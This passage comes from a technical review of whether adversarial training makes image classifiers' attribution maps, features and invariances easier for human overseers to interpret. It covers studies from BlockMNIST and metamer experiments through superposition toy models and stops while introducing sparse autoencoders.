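To avoid this choice, Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew what a network had to use. Each BlockMNIST image has two square blocks, one above the other. One block, randomly the top or the bottom, contains a handwritten 0 or 1 that determines the class. The other contains a patch of straight lines that is the same for both classes.

Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. When Shah and colleagues blanked out the patch, almost no prediction changed, so both kinds of network relied on the digit. But the standard networks' gradients highlighted the patch as well as the digit, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. Far fewer of the robust networks' highest-ranked pixels were in the patch. The result held for other pairs of digits and for a version with all ten digits.

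This is the strongest evidence for the third premise, because it compares each map with what the same network used. However, BlockMNIST contains no misleading cue, so a map that always marked the most meaningful object in the picture would also pass. The overseer of the ferry classifier needs a map that marks the water instead.

### Feature leakage

Shah and colleagues think the standard gradient marks the patch because that block contains the digit in other images. They call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where informative features appear in other images. To test this, they trained standard networks on a version of the dataset with the digit always on top. The gradients then marked the digit and not the patch, as feature leakage predicts. They also ruled out that the marks were left over from the random weights at the start of training.

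Changing the explanation method did not help. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and three other methods all marked the patch in standard networks, but none marked it in robust networks.

The smallest version of the problem uses lists of ten numbers. Nine of the numbers are zero. The tenth is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and it sits at random in one of the first five positions. The last five positions never contain anything. Shah and colleagues proved a theorem about a general form of this dataset, with $d$ blocks and a little noise, for networks with one extremely wide hidden layer. If such a network's training converges, it converges to a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin. They showed that there is a widest-margin classifier whose loss gradient, on every input, satisfies

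$$\big\|\nabla_{x_j} L\big\| = c > 0 \;\;\text{for } j \le d/2, \qquad \big\|\nabla_{x_j} L\big\| = 0 \;\;\text{for } j > d/2$$

Here $x_j$ is the $j$-th block. The gradient correctly leaves out the blocks that never matter, but gives equal weight to all the blocks that could have held the signal. The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that every training run finds it. When Shah and colleagues trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on the ten-number lists, its gradient also spread evenly over the first five positions. After adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.35, the same architecture had a gradient that clearly picked out the one position with the signal.

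Two hand-built classifiers show how robustness can have this effect. The first adds up the first five numbers. The second ignores anything between −0.5 and 0.5 and doubles whatever lies beyond:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} x_i, \qquad g(x) = 2\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big[\text{ReLU}(x_i - 0.5) - \text{ReLU}(-x_i - 0.5)\big]$$

Both give the right answer, 1 or −1, on every list. Suppose the signal is a 1 in position 3. The gradient of $f$ is 1 at all five positions, while the gradient of $g$ is 2 at position 3 and 0 everywhere else. If an attacker lowers every number by 0.35, the output of $f$ drops from 1 to $1 - 5(0.35) = -0.75$, which is wrong, and the output of $g$ drops to $2(0.65 - 0.5) = 0.3$, which is still right. The attack succeeds on $f$ because of the four empty positions, so training against it favors a classifier like $g$ that doesn't react to them. Shah and colleagues leave open how closely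 this describes deep networks.

Whether the gradient of $f$ is unfaithful depends on how someone reads it. It shows exactly what would change the output, including the weakness that the attacker exploits, but it is wrong if read as showing which number in this list decided the answer. Shah and colleagues grant that the leaked marks make sense as a response to possible changes, but they think viewers will usually read them as the parts of the image that mattered. For $g$, both readings give the same answer, so adversarial training seems to make the gradient safer to read the way people tend to read it.

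### Gradients and the decision boundary

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, measured faithfulness against the decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer switches from one class to another. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the boundary's normal vector, which points at right angles to the boundary. Wang and colleagues argue that no other vector faithfully explains the classifier's decision.

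Gradients are harder to interpret in deep networks. A ReLU network divides the input space into many small regions and is linear within each one, so its gradient is constant inside a region and can jump at the edge. If the nearest piece of decision boundary lies in a different region from the image, the gradient at the image may be perpendicular to a surface that isn't part of the boundary. This matters less when the gradient changes slowly between nearby inputs, because the gradient at the image is then close to the gradient at the boundary.

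Proposition 1 puts this into a formula. Suppose that within a distance $\delta$ of the image $x$, the gradient $g_S$ never changes by more than $\lambda$ times the distance moved. Let $x'$ be the nearest point on the boundary, no farther away than $\delta$, and let $n$ be the normal vector there. Then

$$\|n - g_S(x)\| \le \lambda\,\|x - x'\|$$

Wang and colleagues define $n$ as the network's gradient at $x'$, so the one-line proof just applies the assumption at that point. With several classes, this $n$ isn't strictly the boundary's normal vector, because it is the gradient of a single class score. The boundary lies where two class scores are equal, so its normal vector points along the gradient of their difference.

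The proposition alone doesn't imply a tighter bound for robust networks. Their boundaries are farther from the image, which loosens the bound, so $\lambda$ has to fall by more than the distance grows for the bound to tighten. Wang and colleagues therefore measured both quantities in ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet photographs, using several attacks to search for the nearest boundary point.

| Training | Difference between the gradients at the image and at the boundary | Average distance to the boundary |
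|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.48 | 0.548 |
| $\ell_2$ attacks, budget 3 | 0.41 | 2.617 |
| $\ell_\infty$ attacks, budget 4/255 | 2.25 | 2.058 |
| $\ell_\infty$ attacks, budget 8/255 | 1.61 | 1.949 |

The drop from 8.48 to 0.41 could come entirely from shorter gradients, because these are plain $\ell_2$ distances with no correction for gradient length. Robust networks have shorter gradients, since their outputs react less to small changes. For example, the vectors $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$ are 14.1 apart. Divided by 20, they are 0.71 apart but still at right angles. Measuring the angle between the two gradients, or dividing the distance by their length, would show whether their directions are closer. The search also failed to find a boundary point for about a quarter of the images in the first two rows, and in those cases it returned the last point it had tried.

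They also measured something that does not depend on length, the share of a map's positive values that fell inside a box drawn around the object. For plain gradients, this share rose from 47% in the standard network to 60% in the one trained against $\ell_2$ attacks. For integrated gradients, it rose from 50% to 65%. But the box shows where people expect the evidence to be. Wang and colleagues note that the boxes are imperfect as ground truth, because some miss relevant objects and others are too large.

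The boundary standard also conflicts with Shah and colleagues' standard. The gradient of the summing classifier $f$ is the normal vector of its boundary, so Wang and colleagues would call it the only faithful explanation. Shah and colleagues count it as a failure because it does not pick out the number that decided the answer. The gradient of the thresholded classifier $g$ meets both standards. If the signal is in position 3, the shortest path to the boundary lowers that number to 0.5, and the gradient is nonzero only at that position. Robust networks may do well on several tests for this reason, even when the tests disagree about standard networks.

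### Deletion tests on the original network

A more recent comparison scored maps without training any new networks. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trained networks in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added smoothing step. The smoothing step blurs the activations $A$ of an early layer with a filter $G_\sigma$, remixes the blurred channels and adds them back:

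$$A + \text{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big)$$

Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness with a test called ROAD. It removes the highest-ranked pixels first, fills each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels so that the image still looks fairly natural, and records how far the network's performance falls. A higher score means that the network's performance depended more on the pixels the map ranked highest. They averaged each score over 1,000 images that all three networks classified correctly.

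| Dataset | Map | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Gradient | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Fashion MNIST | Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | Gradient | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

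Adversarial training improved both maps on CIFAR-10 and one of the two on ImageNette, but made no real difference on Fashion MNIST. This is a much weaker result than DiffROAR's. The ImageNette network is a poor test, since it classified only 12.2% of attacked images correctly. But the Fashion MNIST network classified 67.7% correctly, and its maps still did not improve. Shah and colleagues found a clear advantage for robust networks on that same dataset after retraining. The two groups used different architectures, so the retraining may not explain the whole disagreement.

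The scores also depend on how well each network tolerates missing pixels, as in Srinivas and Fleuret's deletion test. Small differences in the table, such as 0.22 against 0.21, are probably not meaningful.

People's ratings changed far more than these scores. Bhusal and colleagues showed gradient maps from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, who rated from 1 to 5 how much each map made them trust the network's classification. The students did not know which network had produced which map. The average rating was 2.02 for standard networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 with smoothing. On the same two datasets, the faithfulness of the maps had hardly changed, and accuracy on unaltered images had fallen from 89.9% to 79.9% and from 90.9% to 80.5%, so the networks that students trusted more were wrong about twice as often.

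### Stable maps

Bhusal and colleagues also found that adversarial training made the maps sparser and more stable. On CIFAR-10, the Gini index of the plain gradient rose from 0.49 to 0.68. The maps changed less when the researchers added a little random noise to the image, and smoothing reduced the change further.

A measure that takes the network's outputs into account went the other way. Relative output stability compares the change in the map $\phi$ with the change in the class scores $z$, and takes the worst case over nearby images $x'$ that get the same prediction:

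$$\text{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\big\|\big(\phi(x)-\phi(x')\big)/\phi(x)\big\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

Lower values are better. For plain gradients, adversarial training raised the value from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion MNIST, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on ImageNette. Smoothing reversed over half of the increase on Fashion MNIST and ImageNette, but almost none of it on CIFAR-10. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that a robust network's attribution map can change noticeably even when its outputs barely change.

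The formula may account for part of this. A robust network's class scores should move less when the image changes slightly, which makes the denominator smaller. Sparse maps also have many values near zero, and dividing by them makes the numerator larger. A robust network could therefore get a worse value even if its map were at least as steady as a standard network's.

Stability matters to an overseer because an attribution map that changes with invisible noise is hard to act on. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, proved that a robust model has robust explanations without any extra step. For any other model, smoothing makes the explanations more robust but can also make them less faithful. They proved this for SmoothGrad and supported it with experiments on six explanation methods. The result favors adversarial training over smoothing the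 maps afterward, but it does not show that the robust model's explanations are faithful. Shah and colleagues also point out that an accurate map of an unstable network has to be unstable.

Work on vision transformers has mixed up the two properties. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* repeated experiments by Hu and colleagues (2024), who had presented a method for making these networks "faithful". The method adds random noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary transformer. It involves no adversarial training. Kurek and colleagues found the same general trends, although the comparison methods mostly did worse than in the original. Under attack, the best of the original explanation methods correctly labeled 77% of pixels as object or background with the denoising step and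 73% without it. That step sometimes increased the running time more than tenfold.

Kurek and colleagues also found a counterexample to one of the theorems. The original definition of a faithful transformer requires only that the prediction and the most important parts of the explanation stay nearly the same under small changes. They prefer to call such a network a "robust ViT" (vision transformer). Their results support stability in transformers but provide no direct evidence that adversarial training makes a transformer's maps more faithful.

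Outside images, the evidence is mixed. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) reports more faithful attributions across six datasets and five attribution methods. Its networks were trained with two robustness methods and also on the explanations themselves, so the gain may not come from robustness alone. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful for data other than images, because robust features need not match patterns that people recognize. On this view, the results on photographs are good partly because people and robust networks both rely on large visible shapes.

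### The network that the overseer has

Even a perfectly faithful map of a robust network describes only that network. Someone who has deployed a standard network might train a robust version and mistakenly read its clearer maps as an explanation of the original. For example, the classifiers $f$ and $g$ agree on every list in the dataset, so no test on ordinary data would tell them apart. But the gradient of $g$ marks one position, and an overseer who took it as an explanation of $f$ would miss the four other positions through which an attacker can change $f$'s answer. The same mistake is possible on BlockMNIST, where the standard and robust networks are equally accurate but react differently to changes in the patch.

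The objection does not apply if the overseer deploys the robust network and explains that one, but adversarial training can reduce accuracy. In Bhusal and colleagues' experiments, it lowered accuracy on ImageNette from 96.3% to 70.8%. By their test, the standard networks' gradients on that dataset were at least as faithful, so an overseer who only wanted faithful gradient maps would have lost 25 points of accuracy for no benefit. On BlockMNIST, robustness removed the leakage completely without reducing accuracy. Realistic tasks presumably fall between these two cases.

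An overseer who has to keep the original network can use a method from Wang and colleagues, which replaces the black image used as the baseline for integrated gradients with the nearest point on the network's decision boundary. On a standard ResNet-50, this method put 54% of the positive attribution inside the box around the object, compared with 50% for a black baseline and 55% for SmoothGrad. The robust network reached 65% with the black baseline and 74% with the boundary point. The better baseline therefore recovers only a small part of the difference between the two networks, at least by this measure, on which maps score higher for staying on the object.

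## Whether people understand the features of robust networks better

Attribution maps show which parts of an image a network responds to, but not what a unit deep inside the network detects or whether a person could predict the unit's response to a new image. Researchers have mostly judged both by looking at synthesized pictures, and the pictures from robust networks do look better. A few groups have instead given people tasks with a right answer.

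### Predicting what activates a unit

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested 767 units from nine image networks, including a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. Each participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. From two new photographs, one from each extreme, they then chose the one they thought activated the unit more. Someone guessing would be right half the time. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

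The explanatory images were either real photographs or feature visualizations, which are images synthesized to activate the unit. With feature visualizations, people did significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one, and better than on any other network except GoogLeNet. This confirms with many participants what Engstrom and colleagues had judged by eye. But photographs still helped far more than synthesized images for every network, including the robust one.

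People who saw photographs answered about 80% of the questions correctly, with little variation between networks. If adversarial training had made the units themselves easier to understand, people should also have done better with photographs of what activates them. The improvement therefore seems to be in the pictures of the units and not in the units. A small improvement in the units could have gone unnoticed, since Zimmermann and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about ten percentage points. Photographs are also ambiguous, because a photograph of a bird that activates a feather detector also shows a beak and claws.

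Even the 80% score overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test photographs for each unit came from the extremes of its activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two networks with slightly less extreme photographs. Scores fell sharply when the explanations were photographs, and nearly to chance when they were synthesized images. Neither network was adversarially trained, so we don't know whether the robust network's better pictures would still help on the harder task. An overseer would need pictures that do, because most inputs activate a unit only moderately. The researchers also tested units one at a time, although a network may spread a feature over several units.

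Newer networks have not closed this gap. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and Goetschalckx (2026) asked people to predict where in a new image a feature would be active and to describe what it represents. Across 13,400 responses from 377 participants, the four foundation models, which learn general-purpose image features, were consistently harder to interpret than ordinary supervised networks of the same size. Interpretability did not correlate with performance on any benchmark they examined. This test would suit robust networks well, but the study compared supervised networks with foundation models, so it does not show whether adversarial training makes features easier to understand.

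### What the most activating image leaves out

A feature visualization shows only what a unit responds to most strongly. Two units that both respond most strongly to a close-up of feathers could have identical visualizations, even if one also responds fairly strongly to leaves and the other doesn't respond to them at all.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved a general version of this. Suppose someone knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, and wants to predict its activation on other images. Always guessing the midpoint gives an error of at most $(f_{\max}-f_{\min})/2$. No other rule based on the two images guarantees a smaller error for neural networks in general, because for any rule there is a network with the same two extreme images on which the rule is off by at least that much. No such rule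 can even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

One exception might seem to favor robust networks. If the activation can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance between images, then

$$f(x) \ge f_{\max} - L\,\|x - x_{\max}\|$$

where $x_{\max}$ is the most activating image. An image close enough to $x_{\max}$ must then have a high activation, and Geirhos and colleagues found that a small enough $L$ allows the high-or-low prediction. Robust networks respond more gradually to small changes, so we might expect them to qualify.

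The distances between photographs make this unlikely. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) measured a typical $\ell_2$ distance of about 130 between ImageNet photographs, out of a maximum possible distance of 388. For a unit whose activation runs from 0 to 1, the formula guarantees a value above 0.5 at a distance of 130 only if $L$ is below $0.5/130$, or about 0.0038. But a unit that covers the whole range must have an $L$ of at least $1/388$, or about 0.0026, so to stay below 0.0038 it would have to change almost as slowly as possible everywhere. Adversarial training with a common budget of 3 only discourages fast changes within a distance of 3 from each training photograph.

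Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary network, because a proof about the worst case does not show that visualizations mislead in practice. They synthesized an image for each class of Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet) and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a synthesized cat were about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. The network therefore reaches the right output for synthesized images largely through different processing than it uses for photographs, which may be one reason people learn less from the synthesized images. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations show almost anything without noticeably changing how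 it handles photographs.

The experiment did not include a robust network. Engstrom and colleagues found that the photographs that most activated a robust network's units contained the same patterns as the synthesized images, which suggests that a robust network might process both kinds of image more similarly. Running the same comparison on a robust network would test this directly.

### Images that a network represents identically

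Feature visualizations show what a network is sensitive to, or which changes to its input alter its response. A network also has invariances, which are changes that leave its response the same. People have both as well, so we recognize a cup from many angles but notice if its handle disappears.

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested whether networks have the same invariances as people. The researchers altered random noise until its activations at a chosen layer nearly matched those of a photograph, using the same kind of search Engstrom and colleagues had used on the layer before the output. They called the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that people perceive as the same. When the activations match at one layer, they also match at every later layer,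 so the network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph. If people have the same invariances, they should also recognize the same kind of object in it.

Participants sorted the images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. For standard networks, people recognized metamers from early layers but were near chance on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Adversarial training made metamers significantly more recognizable in every vision network that Feather and colleagues tried, while training on random changes of the same size did not. They found similar results for most of their speech-recognition networks. Even so, people recognized metamers from the late layers of robust networks less reliably than natural images. The multiple-choice format also inflates the scores, because people can do better than chance even on badly distorted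 images.

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) found a much larger improvement with an easier question in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*. They made similar images from the layer just before the output. In one task, people said whether the result looked more like the original image or the noise it started from. In another, people matched each result to one of three possible originals, where guessing would give 33%. The table shows the percentage of answers that picked the correct original.

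| Dataset and network | Original or noise, standard | Original or noise, robust | Matching, standard | Matching, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5.3 | 99.5 | 38.4 | 99.5 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.0 | 95.5 | 34.0 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.2 | 96.0 | 38.6 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.2 | 38.8 | 33.8 | 55.4 |

These scores are compatible with the weaker recognition that Feather and colleagues found. People can tell a blurry shape with the right colors from noise, or match it to one of three photographs, but they may not be able to identify the object.

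The last row also shows that robustness doesn't guarantee human-like invariances. The robust VGG16 and ResNet-18 resisted attacks on CIFAR-10 about equally well, with 48% and 51% accuracy, but people recognized far fewer of the VGG16's images. Similarly, Feather and colleagues found that across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and how well people recognized the metamers was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. They also found that two modified versions of the same architecture were about equally robust, but one had much more recognizable metamers. Something about adversarial training helps, but an overseer can't infer from a higher robustness score that a network's invariances are closer to their own.

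Adversarial training seems to help partly by removing quirks of individual networks. When Feather and colleagues showed one network's metamers to other networks, those networks usually failed to recognize the same images that people failed to recognize. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier for both people and other networks to recognize.

### Searching for less human-like invariances

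A search that starts from noise finds only some of the images that a network represents identically. Nanda and colleagues therefore added a term that pushed the search away from the original's appearance, as measured by LPIPS, while keeping the representation nearly the same. Even for robust networks, this search found images with matching representations that looked nothing like the original. By LPIPS, the share of results closer to the original than to noise fell from 51% to 14% for the robust ImageNet ResNet-50. The share was between 0.3% and 11% for the other robust networks, although for the CIFAR-10 VGG16 it had already been close to zero without the added term.

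These numbers probably exaggerate the failure. The search optimized against much the same measure that later scored the images, and no people judged the results. LPIPS is also stricter than people. On the ordinary images from the robust ResNet-50, it picked the original only 54% of the time, while people picked it 99.5% of the time. LPIPS ranked networks in roughly the same order as people did, so it is more useful for comparing networks than for estimating how often people would pick the original.

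Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, ran a similar search and did show the results to people. They took a unit that represents a class, such as "cup", and looked for images that changed an earlier layer's activations as much as possible while keeping the unit's activation about the same. Changing the pixels mostly affected brightness and contrast, changing a middle layer affected texture and color, and changing a deep layer affected pose or the number of objects.

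Twenty-five people then sorted the images into 12 categories. They recognized the images that most activated the robust ResNet-50's units about as well as photographs, and much better than the standard network's images. But the robust network's invariant images became harder to recognize when the search changed deeper layers, while the standard network's became easier. People still recognized the robust network's invariant images better throughout, but the difference shrank.

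The type of attack used in training may matter. The robust network in the human test was trained against $\ell_2$ attacks. For a version trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the images stayed recognizable to other $\ell_\infty$-trained networks, or became more so, as the search moved deeper. People might not find the same images recognizable.

### Small changes that alter what people see

Robust networks do much better on a test of sensitivity. Gaziv and colleagues used them to guide small changes to photographs, then showed people each image for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose one of nine categories, such as dog, frog or insect. The changes had an $\ell_2$ size of at most 30, less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs. Random changes of that size don't affect what people recognize.

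Image changes guided by a standard ResNet-50 had almost no effect on how people categorized the images. When a robust ResNet-50 guided the changes, the largest ones led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target category had no noticeable effect at these sizes, so the robust network's influence came from the specific changes it guided, which matter to people too.

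The match was incomplete, since changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted a second, separately trained robust network. Networks trained with a budget of 1 were less effective guides than those trained with a budget of 3, and a budget of 10 brought no further improvement.

The experiment strongly supports the claim that robust networks respond to visual features people recognize. But the participants only reported what was in the pictures. They did not predict what the network would do, so the result doesn't show that they understood the network.

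### Shared sensitivities without shared invariances

A network can respond only to things that people also care about and still miss much of what people use. Suppose people call something a ferry only if it has rows of windows and a hull, while a network looks only for the windows. Let $x_1$ be 1 if there are windows and $x_2$ be 1 if there is a hull, and 0 otherwise:

$$f_{\text{network}}(x) = x_1, \qquad f_{\text{people}}(x) = \min(x_1, x_2)$$

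For a picture of a ferry, both functions equal 1. Removing the windows lowers both to 0, so people share the network's sensitivity to windows. Removing the hull changes the answer for people but not for the network, which would also label a hotel as a ferry. A gradient map of the ferry would mark the windows, which is faithful to the network. A reviewer would probably approve of the map, because windows are a sensible reason to call something a ferry, and might not notice that the hull is missing.

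A network is robust if its answer stays the same under changes that people consider unimportant. The metamer test works in the opposite direction, starting with changes that leave the network's response the same and checking whether people's answers stay the same too. As Feather and colleagues point out, a network can be robust and still fail the metamer test, and the ferry network is an example.

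Adversarial training can even make this problem worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied small changes that turn an image into a different class for people but leave the network's answer as it was. If $O(x)$ is the label people give to image $x$, such an altered image $x^*$ satisfies

$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad O(x^*) \ne O(x), \qquad \|x^*-x\| \le \epsilon$$

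An ordinary adversarial example has the opposite fault, because the network's answer changes when people's doesn't.

No single perturbation budget prevents both faults, because pixel distance is a poor measure of what matters to people. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple using a change of $\ell_2$ size 19, yet random noise of the same size is imperceptible. If no change of that size can alter a network's label, the network will still label the pineapple a goldfinch, but training with a much smaller budget offers no protection against harmless changes of size 19.

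They tested this on handwritten digits, where networks can be robust to large changes. They altered digits within a fixed budget, asked 40 people to label them, and looked at the images that people now read as a different digit. When each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.3 (an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3), a standard network agreed with people's new label on 33% of these images. A network adversarially trained with that budget agreed on none. This comparison uses few images, since only about a fifth of the 100 automated attempts clearly changed what people saw. But agreement also fell steadily as the training budget grew.

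A network can be provably robust and still disagree with people about what an image shows. One network was proven to keep the original, correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues altered 50 digits by hand within that limit, and the network agreed with people on only 12% of them. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even where the changes had turned the digit into a different one.

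This result does not transfer directly to photographs, where the perturbations used in training are usually much smaller relative to the changes that alter an object. It also concerns the network's final label rather than its internal representations. Tramèr and colleagues note that Engstrom and colleagues had found the internal representations of robust networks closer to human perception than those of standard networks, and the metamer experiments support this. Adversarial training can therefore improve the invariances of a network's internal layers while making its final answer too insensitive to small but meaningful changes.

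### Where robust classifiers and people disagree

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), the most recent human study, tested how people classify images on which robust classifiers disagree. The researchers took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers. For each pair of classifiers, they searched an image generator's possible outputs for photograph-like pictures that one classifier confidently put in one class and the other put in another, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then each chose between the two classes for a share of the 1,008 images, with ten people judging each image.

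The four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, each on the images designed for it. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be near 50%, because any answer that matched one classifier in a pair contradicted the other. A single classifier could still have scored much higher, and one that matched people's judgments scored about 86% in the researchers' simulations, but none of the four did clearly better than the rest. Agreement stayed near chance even when people were certain of their answers.

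Reznik and colleagues then tested 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the images. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. More robust classifiers did not agree with people significantly more often, although a sample of 17 could easily miss a modest trend.

The study included no standard networks, so it doesn't show that adversarial training failed to help. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier experiments on small images in which people tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with a standard one. The images here were chosen to be difficult for robust classifiers, so people and classifiers should disagree less often on ordinary photographs. But people usually agreed with each other about what these images showed, and an overseer who expected one of the 17 classifiers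 to choose the same label as they did would have been wrong about a third of the time.

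## Whether adversarial training reduces overlap between internal features

The fourth premise is that a robust network's internal structure is easier to recover. Zimmermann and colleagues asked people about one unit at a time, but a single unit can respond to several unrelated things, such as wheels and cat faces. When that unit is active, an overseer can't tell which of them caused it. A leading explanation is that networks store more features than they have units, so features have to share units. If this sharing also makes networks easy to attack, adversarial training should reduce it, which would make robust networks both harder to fool and easier to interpret.

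### More features than dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the sharing in networks small enough to understand completely. The paper treats a feature as a property of the input, such as a floppy ear, that a network represents as a direction in its activation space. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles and the features overlap.

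Their toy network squeezes $n$ features into $m$ dimensions and then tries to recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The vector $x$ lists how strongly each feature is present, column $W_i$ is the direction that stores feature $i$, and $b$ is a list of biases. In the training data, each feature is absent with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

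$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Elhage and colleagues trained this network with five features and two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

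Neighboring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If feature 1 is present with value 1, the other four are absent, and every direction has length 1, then $W^\top h$ is about

$$(1,\; 0.31,\; -0.81,\; -0.81,\; 0.31)$$

The last four numbers should be zero, but the overlap causes interference. The ReLU removes the negative ones, and a bias of −0.31 removes the other two. The network also makes its directions slightly longer to offset what the bias subtracts from feature 1. This breaks down when features 2 and 5, the two neighbors of feature 1, are both present and feature 1 is not. Their interference adds up to 0.62, so after the bias the network still outputs 0.31 for feature 1. But both are rarely present together when each is absent 90% of the time, so storing the extra features helps the network more than the occasional mistakes hurt it.

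### How overlap helps an attacker

An attacker can create the rare combinations on purpose. For directions of length 1, the network's reading of feature $j$ before the bias is

$$x_j + \sum_{i \ne j} x_i\,\langle W_i, W_j\rangle$$

where $\langle W_i, W_j\rangle$ is the overlap between two directions. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.2, positively or negatively, with each of 99 others, which is about the typical overlap when 100 features share 20 dimensions. If the attacker changes each of the 99 by 0.05 in whichever direction raises the reading, the reading goes up by $99 \times 0.2 \times 0.05$, or about 1. That is as much as switching the feature fully on, and the attacker never touched the feature itself. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically move the reading by only 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain adversarial examples, but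 with a network's weights in place of the overlaps.

To test the idea, Elhage and colleagues attacked toy networks with changes of up to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. They also briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition, but removing it completely required training against attacks 80% as long as the input. They predicted that robust networks would have to store fewer features and would therefore perform worse, but might be easier to interpret. They were "hesitant to speculate" about how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

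### Interventions in both directions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this with toy networks that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions. First they varied the amount of superposition by changing how often features were present. Networks with more superposition were again more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where the features settled into opposite pairs. The intervention is slightly awkward because it also changes the inputs on which they measured vulnerability. They argue that any resulting bias should hide the effect, since networks with fewer active features give an attacker fewer ways to attack.

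Gorton and Lewis then varied robustness through adversarial training. Adversarially trained networks stored fewer features per dimension than standard networks trained on equally sparse data, and in one pair they examined closely, the adversarially trained network had about half the average overlap. Using the same data for both networks avoids the earlier problem. However, the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are easier to exploit than others, which would mean that robustness depends on more than the total amount of overlap.

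### Finding the features of a real network

In the toy models, the researchers choose the features and can read the overlaps from $W$. Nobody knows the features of a real network in advance, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activations $h$ as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b), \qquad h' = \sum_i z_i d_i$$

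Each $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, and $z_i$ is the strength with which the SAE uses it. In a common version, training minimizes

$$\|h - h'\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

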